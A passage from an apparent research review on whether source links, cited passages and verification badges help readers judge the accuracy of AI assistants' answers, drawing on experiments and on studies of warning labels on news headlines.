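With a 5% chance of error and a 40% chance that the page would expose it, checking is worth only $0.40, which no longer covers its cost, c. The reader would do better to consult an independent source, if that costs about the same. Interfaces that make checking quicker lower c, so checking becomes worthwhile for smaller risks.

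People who use AI to save time would lose much of that time if they opened every source. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 64% gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Yet 75% of those who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers.

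Pew's 1% therefore doesn't prove that people rely on AI summaries too much. Google's overviews got about 9% of answers wrong in Oumi's test of hard factual questions. Even at that rate, and even if the source always exposes the error, a $0.50 check is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about $5.50, and many searches have much lower stakes. A click rate that low would be worrying for questions about drug doses or legal deadlines. There is some evidence that people adjust to the stakes. Participants in the usability test that The Decoder describes scrolled through more than half of the overview for subjects such as health and finance, but only about a third for subjects such as coupons. Respondents to the 2025 survey also said they took more care over health and politics, though neither finding shows that people take enough care.

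The rule's main weakness is that the reader has to know p and can't learn it from links they don't open. Suppose the reader with the $20 ticket wants to know whether the assistant's error rate is below the 2.5% break-even point. Even if checking catches every error, they would need 119 checks in a row without finding one to reject a rate of 2.5% or more at the usual 5% significance level (0.975¹¹⁹ ≈ 5%). At $0.50 each, those checks would cost almost $60, for a question about a $20 ticket. Someone who sees ten summaries a day and opens a link from 1% of them would need more than three years to do that many checks, and by then the company would have replaced the model several times.

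Sometimes people discover an assistant's mistake without checking, as when a swimmer finds the pool locked. But someone who takes a useless supplement on an assistant's advice and recovers from a cold anyway may come to trust the assistant more. Without feedback, the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment were no better at resisting an assistant that had been wrong every time. Early checks are therefore worth more than the formula implies, because they also help people decide what to check later. A sensible reader would open many links when starting to use an assistant for a new subject, and fewer after learning how reliable it was. Ipsos found that people finished more searches inside the product with more use. That would be reasonable for people who had done those early checks, but Pew's records give little reason to think that many have.

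### Whether a few checkers are enough

A low click rate might not matter if a few careful readers get errors corrected for everyone else. Most people never check an encyclopaedia's footnotes, but they benefit from those who do. If 100,000 people read the same false sentence and 1% check it, 1,000 people could catch the mistake, and a single correction fixes the page for all later readers.

This argument is fairly strong for an AI summary of a popular search, which many people may see in much the same form. It is weak for a chatbot's answer to a personal question, because only one person sees that answer. If that person has a 1% chance of checking it, there is a 99% chance that nobody will. If they find a mistake, they may correct the assistant in the conversation or close the window, and the next person to ask can still get the same error.

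The company may not learn much either. It can count clicks, but a reader who opens a page and leaves looks much the same whether or not the page supported the claim. It can learn more from users' objections in conversation, but Biswas and Lin's data suggest that these cluster in technical subjects, where mistakes are easiest to notice. Errors in other subjects could persist for a long time.

So far, there is also little evidence that users' vigilance is enough. Large numbers of people were already using Google's AI Overviews when Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages supported only about 57% of the health statements attached to them. According to The Decoder, Google has nevertheless argued in a legal dispute that people can verify the source of a false AI-generated claim themselves. They can, but they open the cited links on only roughly one visit in a hundred, so this protects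 very few of them.

Professional auditors are better placed than casual readers to serve as the few checkers. They can open thousands of links, compare products and publish the results, and a company has more reason to respond to a bad score in a newspaper than to one annoyed user. Regular audits by subject would also give readers an estimate of p that they couldn't produce on their own. But anyone with a lot to lose would still have to open the source, because a 5% error rate doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

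## Whether citations help people decide better

A reader who opens a source may still accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The few experiments that record people's decisions about answers known to be right or wrong suggest that good sources help people decide somewhat better, and that a source that only seems to support a wrong answer can make their decisions much worse.

### Links under hard factual questions

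In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people submitted the wrong answer in nine of them. Over the whole study, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source.

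The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 US adults in August 2024. Participants answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question they saw an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both, or neither. Participants never learned whether they were right.

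| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first row looks odd because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Compared with a bare answer, links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers by six points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by ten. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

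AI assistants nearly always explain their answers, so comparing the second and fourth rows is closer to ordinary use. In that comparison, adding links raised agreement with right answers by only two percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by six. Even with links, people adopted more than three quarters of the wrong answers.

Participants opened a link in about a quarter of the cases when links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people without links. When Theta was right, the three figures were 81.7%, 74.8% and 72.7%. Opening links may explain only some of these differences, since people who choose to check may be more careful in general.

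The links were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from the search engine Perplexity and found that all were real and relevant, and that they mostly gave accurate information. When Theta gave a wrong answer, the links therefore usually led to pages that could show the error, which makes checking more useful than when the cited page repeats the assistant's mistake. Kim and colleagues warn that junk links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

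The best display also depends on how often the assistant is right. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have reached the right answer 71% of the time with links alone and 75% with an explanation alone. Links alone protected people best from wrong answers, but also led them to doubt more of the right ones.

People seem to catch an error more often when the evidence against it is already on the screen, which suggests a way to improve on links. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations happened to contradict the answer they were meant to justify. For example, one said that Brazil had more than two thirds of its continent's people, but gave the two populations as about 213 million and 430 million. People gave the right answer 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't, though those three questions may have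 been easier for other reasons.

### Dermatologists and cited passages

In a study by Chanda and colleagues, published in August 2026, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. After choosing an answer, every physician saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, along with the passages it cited. The physician marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

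CORA's language model highlighted relevant sentences in the passages without access to the answer it had given, so that the highlights wouldn't favour that answer. Chanda and colleagues also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that the sources' reputations wouldn't influence the physicians.

Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 did worse.

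Physicians' response to CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought the passages supported it. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted CORA's answer in 76.9% of cases (93 of 121) if at least one passage seemed to support it, and in 34.0% (17 of 50) if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 34.8% of cases (8 of 23) if at least one passage seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 92.0% (23 of 25) if none did.

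The physicians had good reason to consider whether passages supported CORA's answers. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive passage and 65.8% of the time otherwise. This implies that about 85% of CORA's right answers had apparent support, compared with 46% of its wrong ones. Finding support therefore raises the odds that CORA is right from 7:1 to 13:1, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. However, some physicians may have rated passages more favorably because they already knew that the answer was right.

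In that sense their trust was partly calibrated. It is possible to check how well by taking the 219 decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| Physician's view of the passages | Decisions | CORA was right | Physician went with CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 144 | 84% | 75% |
| None supports it | 75 | 67% | 25% |

The last column assumes that physicians who gave up a right answer switched to CORA's. On average, CORA's answer was more likely to be right than the physician's in both rows, and the physicians' larger mistake was rejecting so much of its advice when the passages looked weak. If they had copied CORA every time, their overall accuracy would have been 87.5%, about five points higher than it was. Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational person using the same information. By that standard, many of the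 physicians who gave up a right answer for a well-supported wrong one were responding sensibly to misleading evidence.

The cited passages were still a hazard. One reason to keep a physician in charge is to catch the model's errors, which works only when the physician knows better and holds out. In this study, physicians knew better than the model in 48 cases. They held out in 31 of them, but in only eight of the 23 where a passage seemed to support the error. A better model would make fewer errors, but if the remaining ones tend to come with plausible passages, physicians will be poorly placed to catch them.

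CORA's errors explain only part of the harm. Physicians gave up 23 right answers, 17 when CORA was wrong and six even though CORA's answer matched theirs. Perhaps the passages confused them, or they had second thoughts.

The resistance figures are imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 17.2% to 52.6% for the 34.8% figure and 79.2% to 100% for the 92.0% figure. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

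A more serious limit is that Chanda and colleagues didn't assign support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already losing confidence in their own answer might have been more likely to call a passage supportive. Their doubt would then explain part of the citation's apparent effect. Harder questions could also lead to both confusing passages and more changes of mind.

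No group saw CORA's answer without citations, and no group simply answered a second time without any advice. The rise in accuracy could therefore have come from the advice alone, and some of it from thinking again. The questions also favoured CORA, because the researchers used only those for which its search had found enough material, fewer than half of the original set.

A source can support a wrong answer, for example if a guideline states a general rule that doesn't fit the patient in the question, although Chanda and colleagues argue that no cited source could truly have supported CORA when it was wrong. Their other explanation, that a passage can be about the right disease or drug but lack the fact that settles the question, probably covers more cases. To find out, they propose an experiment in which right and wrong answers would each come with passages that support them, passages that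 are merely on the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

### Showing the passage instead of a link

Most research systems still place citations directly after a claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, found this format in 62% of studies. A quotation or highlighted passage saves the reader from searching a whole page for the relevant sentence.

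Warren and colleagues showed eight people mock-ups of designs for presenting sources before running their experiment, which found no detectable rise in trust from source icons. In one mock-up, clicking a citation opened a panel with excerpts from the page. In another, a bubble marked "Researched" expanded into an overview of the sources. The experiment included neither design, so it did not measure how they would affect people's judgement.

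In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 US adults to judge whether an AI had correctly extracted details, such as a study's location or main finding, from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. A third saw a second AI's explanation of whether the answer was right.

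Irons and colleagues report how often people accepted answers and how often their judgements were correct. If people accepted a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, then

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3b

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

The group with paragraphs had an acceptance rate of 64.7% and an accuracy of 83.1%, so a is about 84% and b is about 19%. The same calculation works for the other groups.

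| Evidence shown | Average time | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% | 65 points |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% | 65 points |
| Explanation by a second AI | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% | 39 points |

The paragraphs made people slightly more sceptical of both right and wrong answers, but people who read them told the two apart as well as those who had the whole article, and took less time. People who read the explanation were faster still, but they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%. These differences could be due to chance, so accuracy alone would not have revealed how often people who read the explanation accepted wrong answers.

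People didn't rate the second AI's explanation as more trustworthy than the paragraphs or the article. But those who saw the explanation gave the AI that had produced the original answers a higher rating, 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the group with paragraphs and 4.1 in the group with the article. The second AI's approval apparently made the first one look better. This is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had told the second AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

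This experiment probably overstates how well paragraphs work. The wrong answers were deliberate fabrications, and some were easy to catch, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta. Irons and colleagues also excluded people who repeatedly failed to open the evidence, so the results describe readers who look at it. No group judged the answers without any evidence, so the experiment shows how paragraphs compare with an article but not how much either helps.

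In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that people will look at evidence when it is close at hand. Their 208 participants saw claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to reveal documents. 64% of participants opened both boxes for every claim, and only three people never opened any. People usually open links far less often, but these participants were doing a paid task with little else to look at.

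Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. Every participant had access to the documents, so we can't tell how much of this 38-point gap the documents produced. Also, the alternative to using the verdict was to "do more research", which is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Of these, 55% to 57% opened everything, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation, but both groups were about equally likely to use wrong verdicts. This differs from Irons and colleagues' result, perhaps because these participants could read the documents as well as the explanation.

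The documents carried no source names, and participants looked for other signs of quality. Several took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. An excerpt with a precise figure could therefore persuade readers even if the figure is irrelevant to the claim.

Two experiments compared an evidence display with no display. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, each citation opened a small window with the steps and results of the data analysis. These citations seemed to help people rate right statements higher and wrong statements lower. The window lowered ratings of wrong statements more than the program code did, but it was not detectably better at raising ratings of right ones. People rated only the statements' accuracy, so the results show that their beliefs improved but not how they would act on them.

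*HoT* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for highlights that connect facts in a question to the places where a model uses them. Sixty-three students checked answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension problems. The highlights made them faster, but also seem to have led them to trust some wrong answers. Highlights only show readers where to look, but a reader in a hurry may assume the highlighted text has already been checked.

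### Breaking answers into claims

A more ambitious approach is to compare the whole answer with its sources. The *PaperTrail* interface, which matches an answer's claims to evidence in research papers, also shows which of the papers' claims the answer includes (teal cards) and which relevant ones it omits (red cards). A bar shows the proportion of each.

PaperTrail's designers tested it on 26 researchers at NASA, who edited two AI-written drafts of roughly 300 words about missions to Mars. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an ordinary interface that showed the cited text when they clicked on a sentence. Trust in the AI was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a moderate difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

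Researchers edited the draft about as much with PaperTrail as with the ordinary interface. Reliance was measured by the similarity between the draft and the researcher's final version, where 1 means no edits. It was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface. Several participants blamed the 20-minute limit on each task. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

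Neither figure shows whether PaperTrail improved discernment. A researcher who checks a draft carefully and finds it correct will leave it alone, and will score the same as one who never checked it. Nobody counted how many errors the drafts contained or how many the researchers removed. The fall in trust is also hard to interpret. A short answer must omit most of what four papers contain, so the red cards could lower trust in an answer that has no mistakes.

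*Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that lets readers expand a citation into excerpts that support or contradict the claim. If an excerpt relies on earlier research, readers can expand it into passages from that research. Fifteen people with experience of academic papers used the interface to review claims in AI answers. They opened excerpts in the original papers a median of 20 times each, and their revised claims seemed to draw on more information than the ones they wrote with a simpler interface.

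This is good evidence that the participants checked more, but they were there to check. The study didn't measure whether they became better at separating true claims from false ones. The excerpts also come only from papers the answer cites. If the AI picked its sources from one side of a dispute, readers would see little of the other side, however many excerpts they opened.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested an assistant that helps writers develop stories about climate change. The assistant quotes from a library of 162 documents. Software compares each quotation with its source document and underlines it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one and red for a weak one. Clicking a quotation opens the document at that passage. Twenty-six creative professionals used this version and a plain one that had numbered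 citations but no underlines.

The yellow and red underlines usually marked faulty quotations. Of the assistant's 1,340 quotations, 84 had one of these underlines. The researchers checked those 84 by hand and found 79 faulty, including 37 that the assistant had invented and 36 that it had attributed to the wrong source. Writers also hovered more often over each red underline than over each green one, so the colours directed some of their attention to quotations that needed checking.

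Xu, Zhao and colleagues report that people hovered over citations an average of 3.5 times each in the plain version and 21.4 times in the coloured version. But almost 95% of the hovers in the coloured version were over underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Hovers over the numbered citations fell from about 90 in total to 30. People opened sources 2.6 times each, up from 1.8, but that difference could easily be chance. The clearest increase was in visits shorter than 30 seconds.

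Trust rose too, from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. About 94% of the underlines were green, so the writers mostly saw signs of approval. Some may have taken green to mean that a quotation was true, when the software had checked only that it matched a document. The researchers didn't record whether writers removed the faulty quotations, which would have directly measured whether they made better decisions.

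### The cost in time and attention

These displays take up screen space and reading time. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) cites research from 2004 and 2010 to argue that too many citations can reduce satisfaction, slow people down and make their decisions less accurate. That research predates AI assistants, but some of the newer experiments suggest the same.

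The evidence is strongest for PaperTrail, which users rated as less usable than the ordinary interface (4.48 against 5.05). One user described it as cluttered on a small laptop screen. It also took about 90 seconds to respond to a new question, and these delays were one reason the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study. Yet participants reported almost exactly the same mental workload with both interfaces, so the extra detail may have irritated them more than it tired them.

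With the coloured underlines, ratings of information overload rose from 2.15 to 2.88 out of 7. That is still low, and the rise wasn't quite statistically significant. Frustration fell by about the same amount, but that change wasn't significant either.

Evidence can add time or save it, depending on what it is compared with. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links under a bare answer added 11 seconds on average when Theta was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. The extra time on wrong answers may have been useful, if people were working out why the source and the answer disagreed. But an excerpt can save time for people who would have opened the source anyway. In the study by Irons and colleagues, participants who saw three paragraphs took 13 seconds less than those who saw the whole article, and found the task less demanding.

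Saving 13 seconds can change which answers are worth checking. Suppose a reader values their time at $15 an hour and the assistant is wrong 5% of the time. Reading the whole article costs about 19 cents of that time, and readers who did so caught 74% of the errors. By the rule in the previous section, reading it is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $5.20. Reading the paragraphs costs 14 cents, and readers caught 81% of the errors, which lowers the threshold to about $3.40. This comparison slightly favors the paragraphs because it ignores right answers that people wrongly rejected, and they rejected more of those with the paragraphs than with the article.

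Delay is probably a temporary problem for the complicated designs, since faster models should help. *Attribution Gradients* describes a system too slow for existing search engines. Its designers accepted the delay because they wanted to test the best version they could build. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a standard search formula picked the three paragraphs by matching words, without a language model.

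Short excerpts leave things out, and faster software won't change that. People judged answers about simple details, such as a study's location, about equally well with all three kinds of evidence. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were the most accurate, although their lead over those with paragraphs could be due to chance. The group with paragraphs also rejected more of these answers, possibly because they couldn't find everything they needed to confirm them. Irons and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of evidence together, so that readers could check a simple detail in the excerpt and a summary in the full article.

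## Whether a badge on one claim changes belief in the others

Readers can take in a green tick much faster than an excerpt, which takes half a minute to read. But few systems can check everything they write, so badges often appear beside only some claims. Their effect on trust therefore depends partly on what readers conclude about the claims without badges.

### A badge that was always right

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a panel that appears beside a text and shows how much of it has been verified. For a true text, the panel showed "5/5" claims verified and named three sources. For a fabricated text, it showed a null reading.

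Eighty-one people each read three short texts, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some texts were true and others were fluent but made up, such as a history of silk under a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Each person saw one text with the panel, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with nothing added, and rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

| Display | True texts | Fabricated texts | Difference |
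|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 | +1.66 |
| Verification panel | 8.08 | 3.93 | +4.15 |

Without any display, people couldn't tell the true texts from the fabricated ones. They believed the fabricated texts half a point more, a difference that could easily be chance. With the panel, they believed the true texts 4.15 points more, or 1.82 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The panel raised belief in true texts and lowered belief in fabricated ones by similar amounts, as a calibrating display should. One participant wrote of the passage with verified claims, "I was more inclined to believe that".

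However, the panel's readings could not be wrong, because Zhang and colleagues knew which texts they had invented and set the readings by hand. They therefore describe the result as an upper limit on what the display could achieve. The panel added more than two points to the ratings of true texts, and it might well have done the same for false ones if it had shown "5/5" beside them, which never happened in the study.

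The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues didn't pair every topic with every display. The only fabricated text shown with a panel was about matcha, while the true texts shown with panels were about silk and quantum computing. If the matcha text was less convincing on its own, the panel didn't cause all of the 4.15-point gap.

Also, no group read all three texts without panels. Everyone who rated an unmarked fabrication saw a "5/5" panel on another text, and everyone who rated an unmarked true text saw a null reading on another. If these readings also affected belief in the unmarked texts, they could have raised the ratings of the fabrications and lowered those of the true text. The unmarked ratings differ in that direction, but by too little to support a conclusion.

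### The score meant to drive the panel

In a real product, software would have to decide what the panel shows. Zhang and colleagues built a score for this purpose. A program splits the text into claims, searches the web for each one and looks at the top three results. Each result gets a weight w, which is the website's reputation multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's keywords that appear in the search snippet. Reputation is 1 for sites such as Wikipedia, universities and major news outlets, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for everything else. The program then computes

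score = K × tanh[(1/5) × Σ (total w for each claim)^1.2]

The sum Σ runs over all the claims in the text, and tanh maps any positive number to a value between 0 and 1. K measures consistency. The model answers the same question five times, and K is the share of answer pairs that don't contradict each other.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, 41 of which another model had labeled false. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sound answer scores better than a randomly chosen false one. The full score's AUC was 0.535, where guessing would give 0.5. Web evidence alone reached 0.47 and consistency alone 0.60. On 50 questions about recent events, consistency reached 0.92, but only three of those answers were false.

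The web evidence probably did so badly because 150 of the questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and many web pages repeat them. The keyword method can't detect disagreement either. It looks for capitalised words, which are mostly names, and Einstein's name appears both on pages that repeat the myth that he failed mathematics and on pages that debunk it.

The formula also adds up the evidence for all the claims without dividing by their number, which is a weakness when a text is only partly verified. Suppose each supported claim has one perfectly matching, reputable source and the model's answers are consistent. A text with five supported claims out of five scores tanh(5/5), or 0.76. If the writer adds five unsupported claims, the score is still 0.76, so it can't distinguish a fully supported text from a half-supported one. Longer answers also tend to score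 higher. This may partly explain why answers about established facts, which were nearly twice as long, averaged 0.79 while answers about recent events averaged 0.64, though Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how settled the knowledge is.

By a rough calculation, a panel driven by this score could make readers overconfident by around 20 percentage points if they responded as they did in the experiment. If we treat the 0-to-10 ratings as probabilities, the "5/5" panel raised belief in a true text from 58% to 81%. If scores follow bell curves and the better-scoring half of texts get a panel, an AUC of 0.535 justifies a rise to only about 60%.

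A human checker could do better, but readers may not notice if the checking gets worse. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which AI study materials carried an "expert-verified" label. Students seem to have relied on the label instead of checking the materials themselves, and they trusted it because they knew the tutor who had checked them. The label could stay on the materials even if the tutor began to skim them, for example because the AI produced them faster than anyone could read. The paper recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when.

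### Halo and contrast

If six of the ten claims in an answer have badges, readers may trust the other four more because an answer with so much verified content seems careful (a halo effect). Or they may trust the four less because they wonder why those claims have no badge (a contrast effect). If the marks are warnings instead, a contrast effect makes the unmarked claims look better, because they sit beside claims marked as false.

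A rational reader's inference should depend on which claims get marks. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and a program checks half of the true claims (40) and half of the false ones (10) without error.

If the program puts badges on the true claims it has checked, 60 claims remain unmarked. Forty of them are true but unchecked, and 20 are false, including the 10 it checked and rejected. Belief in an unmarked claim should therefore fall from 80% to 67% (40/60). If the program instead puts warnings on the false claims it has found, 90 claims remain unmarked and 80 of them are true, so belief should rise to 89%. If it uses both marks, only the 50 unchecked claims remain unmarked. Forty of them are true, so belief should stay at 80%.

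More generally, if p is the share of claims that are true and q is the share that the program checks, belief in an unmarked claim should be

with badges only: p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

with warnings only: p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

| Share of claims checked | Badges only | Warnings only | Both marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% | 80% |
| 90% | 29% | 98% | 80% |

A missing badge is a strong reason for doubt if the program checks almost everything, but it means hardly anything if the program checks little. Readers need to know how much the program checks, and the ticks don't show this. A reader who assumes that every unmarked claim is merely unchecked will still give it an 80% chance of being true, which is 13 points too high in the middle row and 51 points too high in the last.

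This arithmetic treats each claim separately, but badges can also be evidence about the whole answer. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are good, with 95% of their claims true, and half are poor, with 65% true. The average is still 80%, and the program still checks half the claims and puts badges on the true ones. If the reader knows nothing about the rest of the answer, an unmarked claim has a 67% chance of being true, as before. But if the answer has four other claims and all of them carry badges, it is probably a good answer, and the chance rises to 81%. The reader is then right to trust the unmarked claim about as much as if there were no badges at all.

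A rise or fall in belief in unmarked claims doesn't by itself show that readers are reasoning badly. To judge that, researchers also need to know how the marks were assigned and how many of the unmarked claims were true.

### The implied truth effect

Most of the evidence on spillover comes from studies of news headlines. In December 2016, Facebook began adding "Disputed" tags to stories that fact-checkers had debunked. Such warnings reduce belief in the headlines that carry them. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) reports this effect across 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in total. But fact-checkers can't check every false story, and readers might take a missing warning as a sign that a story has passed a fact-check.

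In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warning tags on some false headlines slightly increased belief in the untagged ones. In 2017, 5,271 Americans judged the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the 12 false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 among participants who saw no tags. Among those who saw tags, the tagged headlines averaged 0.187 and the untagged false ones 0.229. Ratings of true headlines, which were all untagged, also rose, from 0.530 to 0.542. The increase for untagged headlines was statistically significant and about a third as large as the decrease for tagged ones.

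Some participants confirmed the explanation. When Pennycook and colleagues asked what a missing tag meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

A second experiment, in 2019, used a clearer mark, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, who all sometimes shared political content, said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. One group saw no stamps. Another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

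| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with a stamp | n/a | n/a | 46.0% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, people were more willing to share unstamped headlines, including the four that were false. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. The share of people who thought unstamped headlines had been verified also fell, from 38.3% to 16.0%.

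Participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps became more willing to share unstamped headlines, and they had good reason to trust them more. Pennycook and colleagues had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and that a missing stamp could mean either "unchecked" or "found to be true". In this group, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines (80%) were true, compared with 50% of all headlines. In the group that saw both kinds of stamp, four of the eight unstamped headlines (50%) were true. The evidence for an unstamped headline was therefore no worse than it would have been without stamps, yet people in this second group were less willing to share one. They may have become reluctant to share anything unverified once verified stories were available. Pennycook and colleagues suspect that something besides perceived accuracy was involved, such as concern for one's reputation.

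This second experiment measured willingness to share, so it is only indirect evidence about belief. It also had no group that saw "TRUE" stamps alone, which would have most closely matched an AI answer with badges on some claims. In such a group, only four of the 20 unstamped headlines would have been true, so belief in them should have fallen to 20%. It is unknown whether people would have drawn that conclusion.

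Pennycook and colleagues warn that if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third of false headlines, warnings could make people believe false news more on average. The break-even point follows from the sizes of the two effects:

share tagged = rise for untagged headlines ÷ (rise for untagged headlines + fall for tagged ones)

The sharing figures give 6.4/(6.4 + 13.7), or about a third. But the regression estimates from the first experiment, which measured belief, give 0.0112/(0.0112 + 0.0324), or about a quarter. Both calculations assume that the effects stay the same size no matter how many headlines have tags. A rational reader would respond less to a missing tag when tags are rare, and accurate warnings would always reduce that reader's average belief in false claims. In the example with 100 claims, this average falls from 80% to 44%, because belief in ten of the 20 false claims drops to zero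 and belief in the other ten rises only to 89%. Warnings could backfire in the first experiment because people barely reacted to the tags themselves.

### Attempts to find the effect again

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, looked for the same spillover among 2,994 Americans. Participants saw nine headlines, six of them false. In some groups, four of the false headlines were tagged "Disputed" or "Rated false". The tags lowered belief in the tagged headlines far more than in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment. The share of people who accepted a false headline fell from 29% to 19% with "Disputed" and to 16% with "Rated false". Belief in untagged false headlines rose, but the increase was not statistically significant.

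*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested labels saying that AI had written a headline. The labels made the headlines that carried them seem less accurate but had no significant effect on unlabelled ones in either of two experiments, which had 4,976 participants in total. Labels reading "False" also had no significant effect on unlabelled true headlines. The test couldn't detect an effect on unlabelled false headlines because every false headline was labelled.

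These results look like failures to replicate, but the estimates are close to each other once they are on a common scale:

| Experiment | Mark on other headlines | Change for unmarked headlines, as a share of the rating scale | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, 2017 | "Disputed" | +1.1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Clayton and colleagues | "Disputed" | +0.7% | −2.6% to 3.9% |
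| Clayton and colleagues | "Rated false" | +1.3% | −1.3% to 3.9% |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | AI-generated | +0.8% | −0.8% to 2.2% |

The rows for Clayton and colleagues cover false headlines only, and Altay and Gilardi's figure combines accuracy ratings with willingness to share. All four estimates are positive and about 1%. Clayton and colleagues say their study was not precise enough to detect an effect as small as the original one. Judging by how much their participants' ratings varied, they would have needed about 11,000 ratings per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, but they had about 8,000 across all groups. The implied truth effect for headlines is probably real but very small, at least when the warnings are discreet.

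Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning about misleading articles, shown before any headlines. It lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points on a four-point scale and in true ones by 0.12, so it made people more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. Among people who had seen this warning, "Rated false" tags were associated with 0.17 points higher belief in true headlines. Perhaps the tags reassured people that somebody was catching the false stories. But this was one of several comparisons, so the result may be due to chance.

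An experiment on images found a clearer spillover. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed news posts with pictures to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. The posts paired true and false claims with either AI-generated or human-made pictures. When the AI-generated pictures carried labels, participants were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures. Belief in true claims with human-made pictures didn't change detectably.

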